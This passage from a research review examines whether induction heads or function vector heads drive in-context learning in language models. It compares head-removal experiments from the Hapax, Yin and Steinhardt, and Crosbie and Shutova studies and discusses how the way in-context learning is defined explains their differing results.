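Hapax also clarifies what Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score measures. In the extra runs with ordinary training, the loss on the 500th token suddenly fell to about 0.42 nats below the loss on the 50th, close to the gap Olsson and colleagues found. Under Hapax, the gap stayed near zero and then reversed, so the models predicted the later token worse than the earlier one. By this score, they had no in-context learning, yet they could still do abstractive few-shot tasks.

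Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only tokens that copying could not predict. The sudden jump disappeared from the ordinary model's curve, and the model's score no longer differed significantly from the Hapax model's. The jump in the usual score therefore seems to come mainly from copying. Nearly a third of the tokens in their training text complete a repeat of an earlier pair, so learning to copy has a large effect on the average loss.

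This weakens the case for Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads play a major part in general in-context learning, beyond literal copying. Their experiments removing heads from small models, and the later experiments with influential documents, show that the heads and the score change together. But if the score mostly measures copying, these results are much weaker evidence about tasks where the answer can't be copied.

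### Function vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* makes a similar distinction in fully trained models. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, such as turning a word into its opposite. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. A head's score is how much the replacement raises the probability of the right answer.

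In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the induction heads and function vector heads were mostly different. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the measures were correlated, and a typical function vector head scored higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads.

This correlation matters when researchers remove heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either induction heads or function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy, and that removing function vector heads reduced it more, especially in larger models. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, models with more than 1 billion parameters lost about as little accuracy as when random heads were removed. Removing function vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

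The result reversed with Olsson and colleagues' score. Induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap between the two kinds of head narrowed as models grew. In the smallest model, the two kinds had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so studies of small models could overstate the importance of induction heads in larger ones.

### Evidence that removing induction heads hurts few-shot learning

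Crosbie and Shutova (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from two public models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. For Llama, 1% is about ten heads.

Some of their tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have memorised. In one, repeating sequences such as "X H X H" were labelled "Foo", and random sequences such as "Z E W F" were labelled "Bar". After ten examples, the model had to label a new sequence, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

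| Llama-3-8B, ten examples | Whole model | 1% of heads removed: induction | 1% of heads removed: random | Induction attention blocked in the same 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 65.3% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 68.7% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 56.5% |

For the last column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This did nearly as much harm as removing the heads, which suggests that they contribute mainly through this attention pattern. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern often did more harm than removing the heads.

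The results extended to ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved a model's accuracy over a prompt with none. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama's heads reduced this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for the same number of random heads. On one sentiment task, the examples then slightly lowered accuracy.

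### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Yin and Steinhardt and the 2022 work conflict mostly because they use "in-context learning" to mean different things. The 2022 work measured how the loss falls as a text gets longer, which depends heavily on repetition, while Yin and Steinhardt measured whether a model can pick up a task from examples. A result about one need not hold for the other, and the Hapax models show that the two can move in different directions during training.

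But Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, so their disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt needs another explanation. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier experiments also removed heads that partly act as function vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for this. Their blocking experiment doesn't rule it out either, because a function vector head might gather information about the task by attending to the same labels.

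This explanation has a gap, though. In the seven models without overlap in the top 2%, sparing the top function vector heads makes no difference until more than 2% of the heads are removed. Crosbie and Shutova saw large effects after removing only 1%, so the heads they removed probably didn't include the strongest function vector heads, unless the overlap is greater in their models, which neither team measured.

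The choice of tasks may account for more of the difference. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the right label always appears in the prompt, and the model only has to work out which earlier examples resemble the new one. An induction head that matches loosely could do this. Many of the tasks in the collection that Yin and Steinhardt drew on need an answer that isn't in the prompt. In the Hapax results, too, performance fell a lot on tasks where the answer could be copied from the prompt, but little or not at all on the others.

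*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. Removing all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters also became much worse, but still did better than chance.

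Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish ordinary induction heads from "concept" induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word instead of one token at a time. Ordinary induction heads were vital for copying nonsense, and concept heads for translating words. When the researchers removed the ordinary heads, models sometimes paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Concept heads also formed under Hapax, with scores similar to those in the ordinary model, so suppressing literal copying doesn't suppress every kind of copying.

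### Do induction heads have to come first?

A model might need induction heads earlier in training even if they contribute little to abstract tasks once it is finished. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared in Pythia at around step 1,000, and function vector heads only at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function vector scores rose. They found no function vector heads that became induction heads.

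Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction heads could be an early stage of function vector heads, a simpler solution that the model replaces once it has learned a better one. Or the same heads could do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. They favour the first, but point out that some function vector heads never had high induction scores. If the second were right, removing function vector heads that have no induction role should have done little harm, but it did serious harm.

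They suggested testing the first explanation by removing induction heads during training, and Hapax comes close to doing so. Function vector heads still formed in the Hapax models, and removing them still reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks, so a large group of strong induction heads is not a necessary first step. However, one strong prefix-matching head and several weaker ones remained, and these may have been enough.

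The two models may also perform abstract tasks in different ways. Removing just the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax model lost accuracy more slowly as the researchers removed more of these heads. Ordinary training seems to make abstract tasks depend on parts of the copying circuit, but a model trained with little reward for copying can learn those tasks while relying less on those parts.
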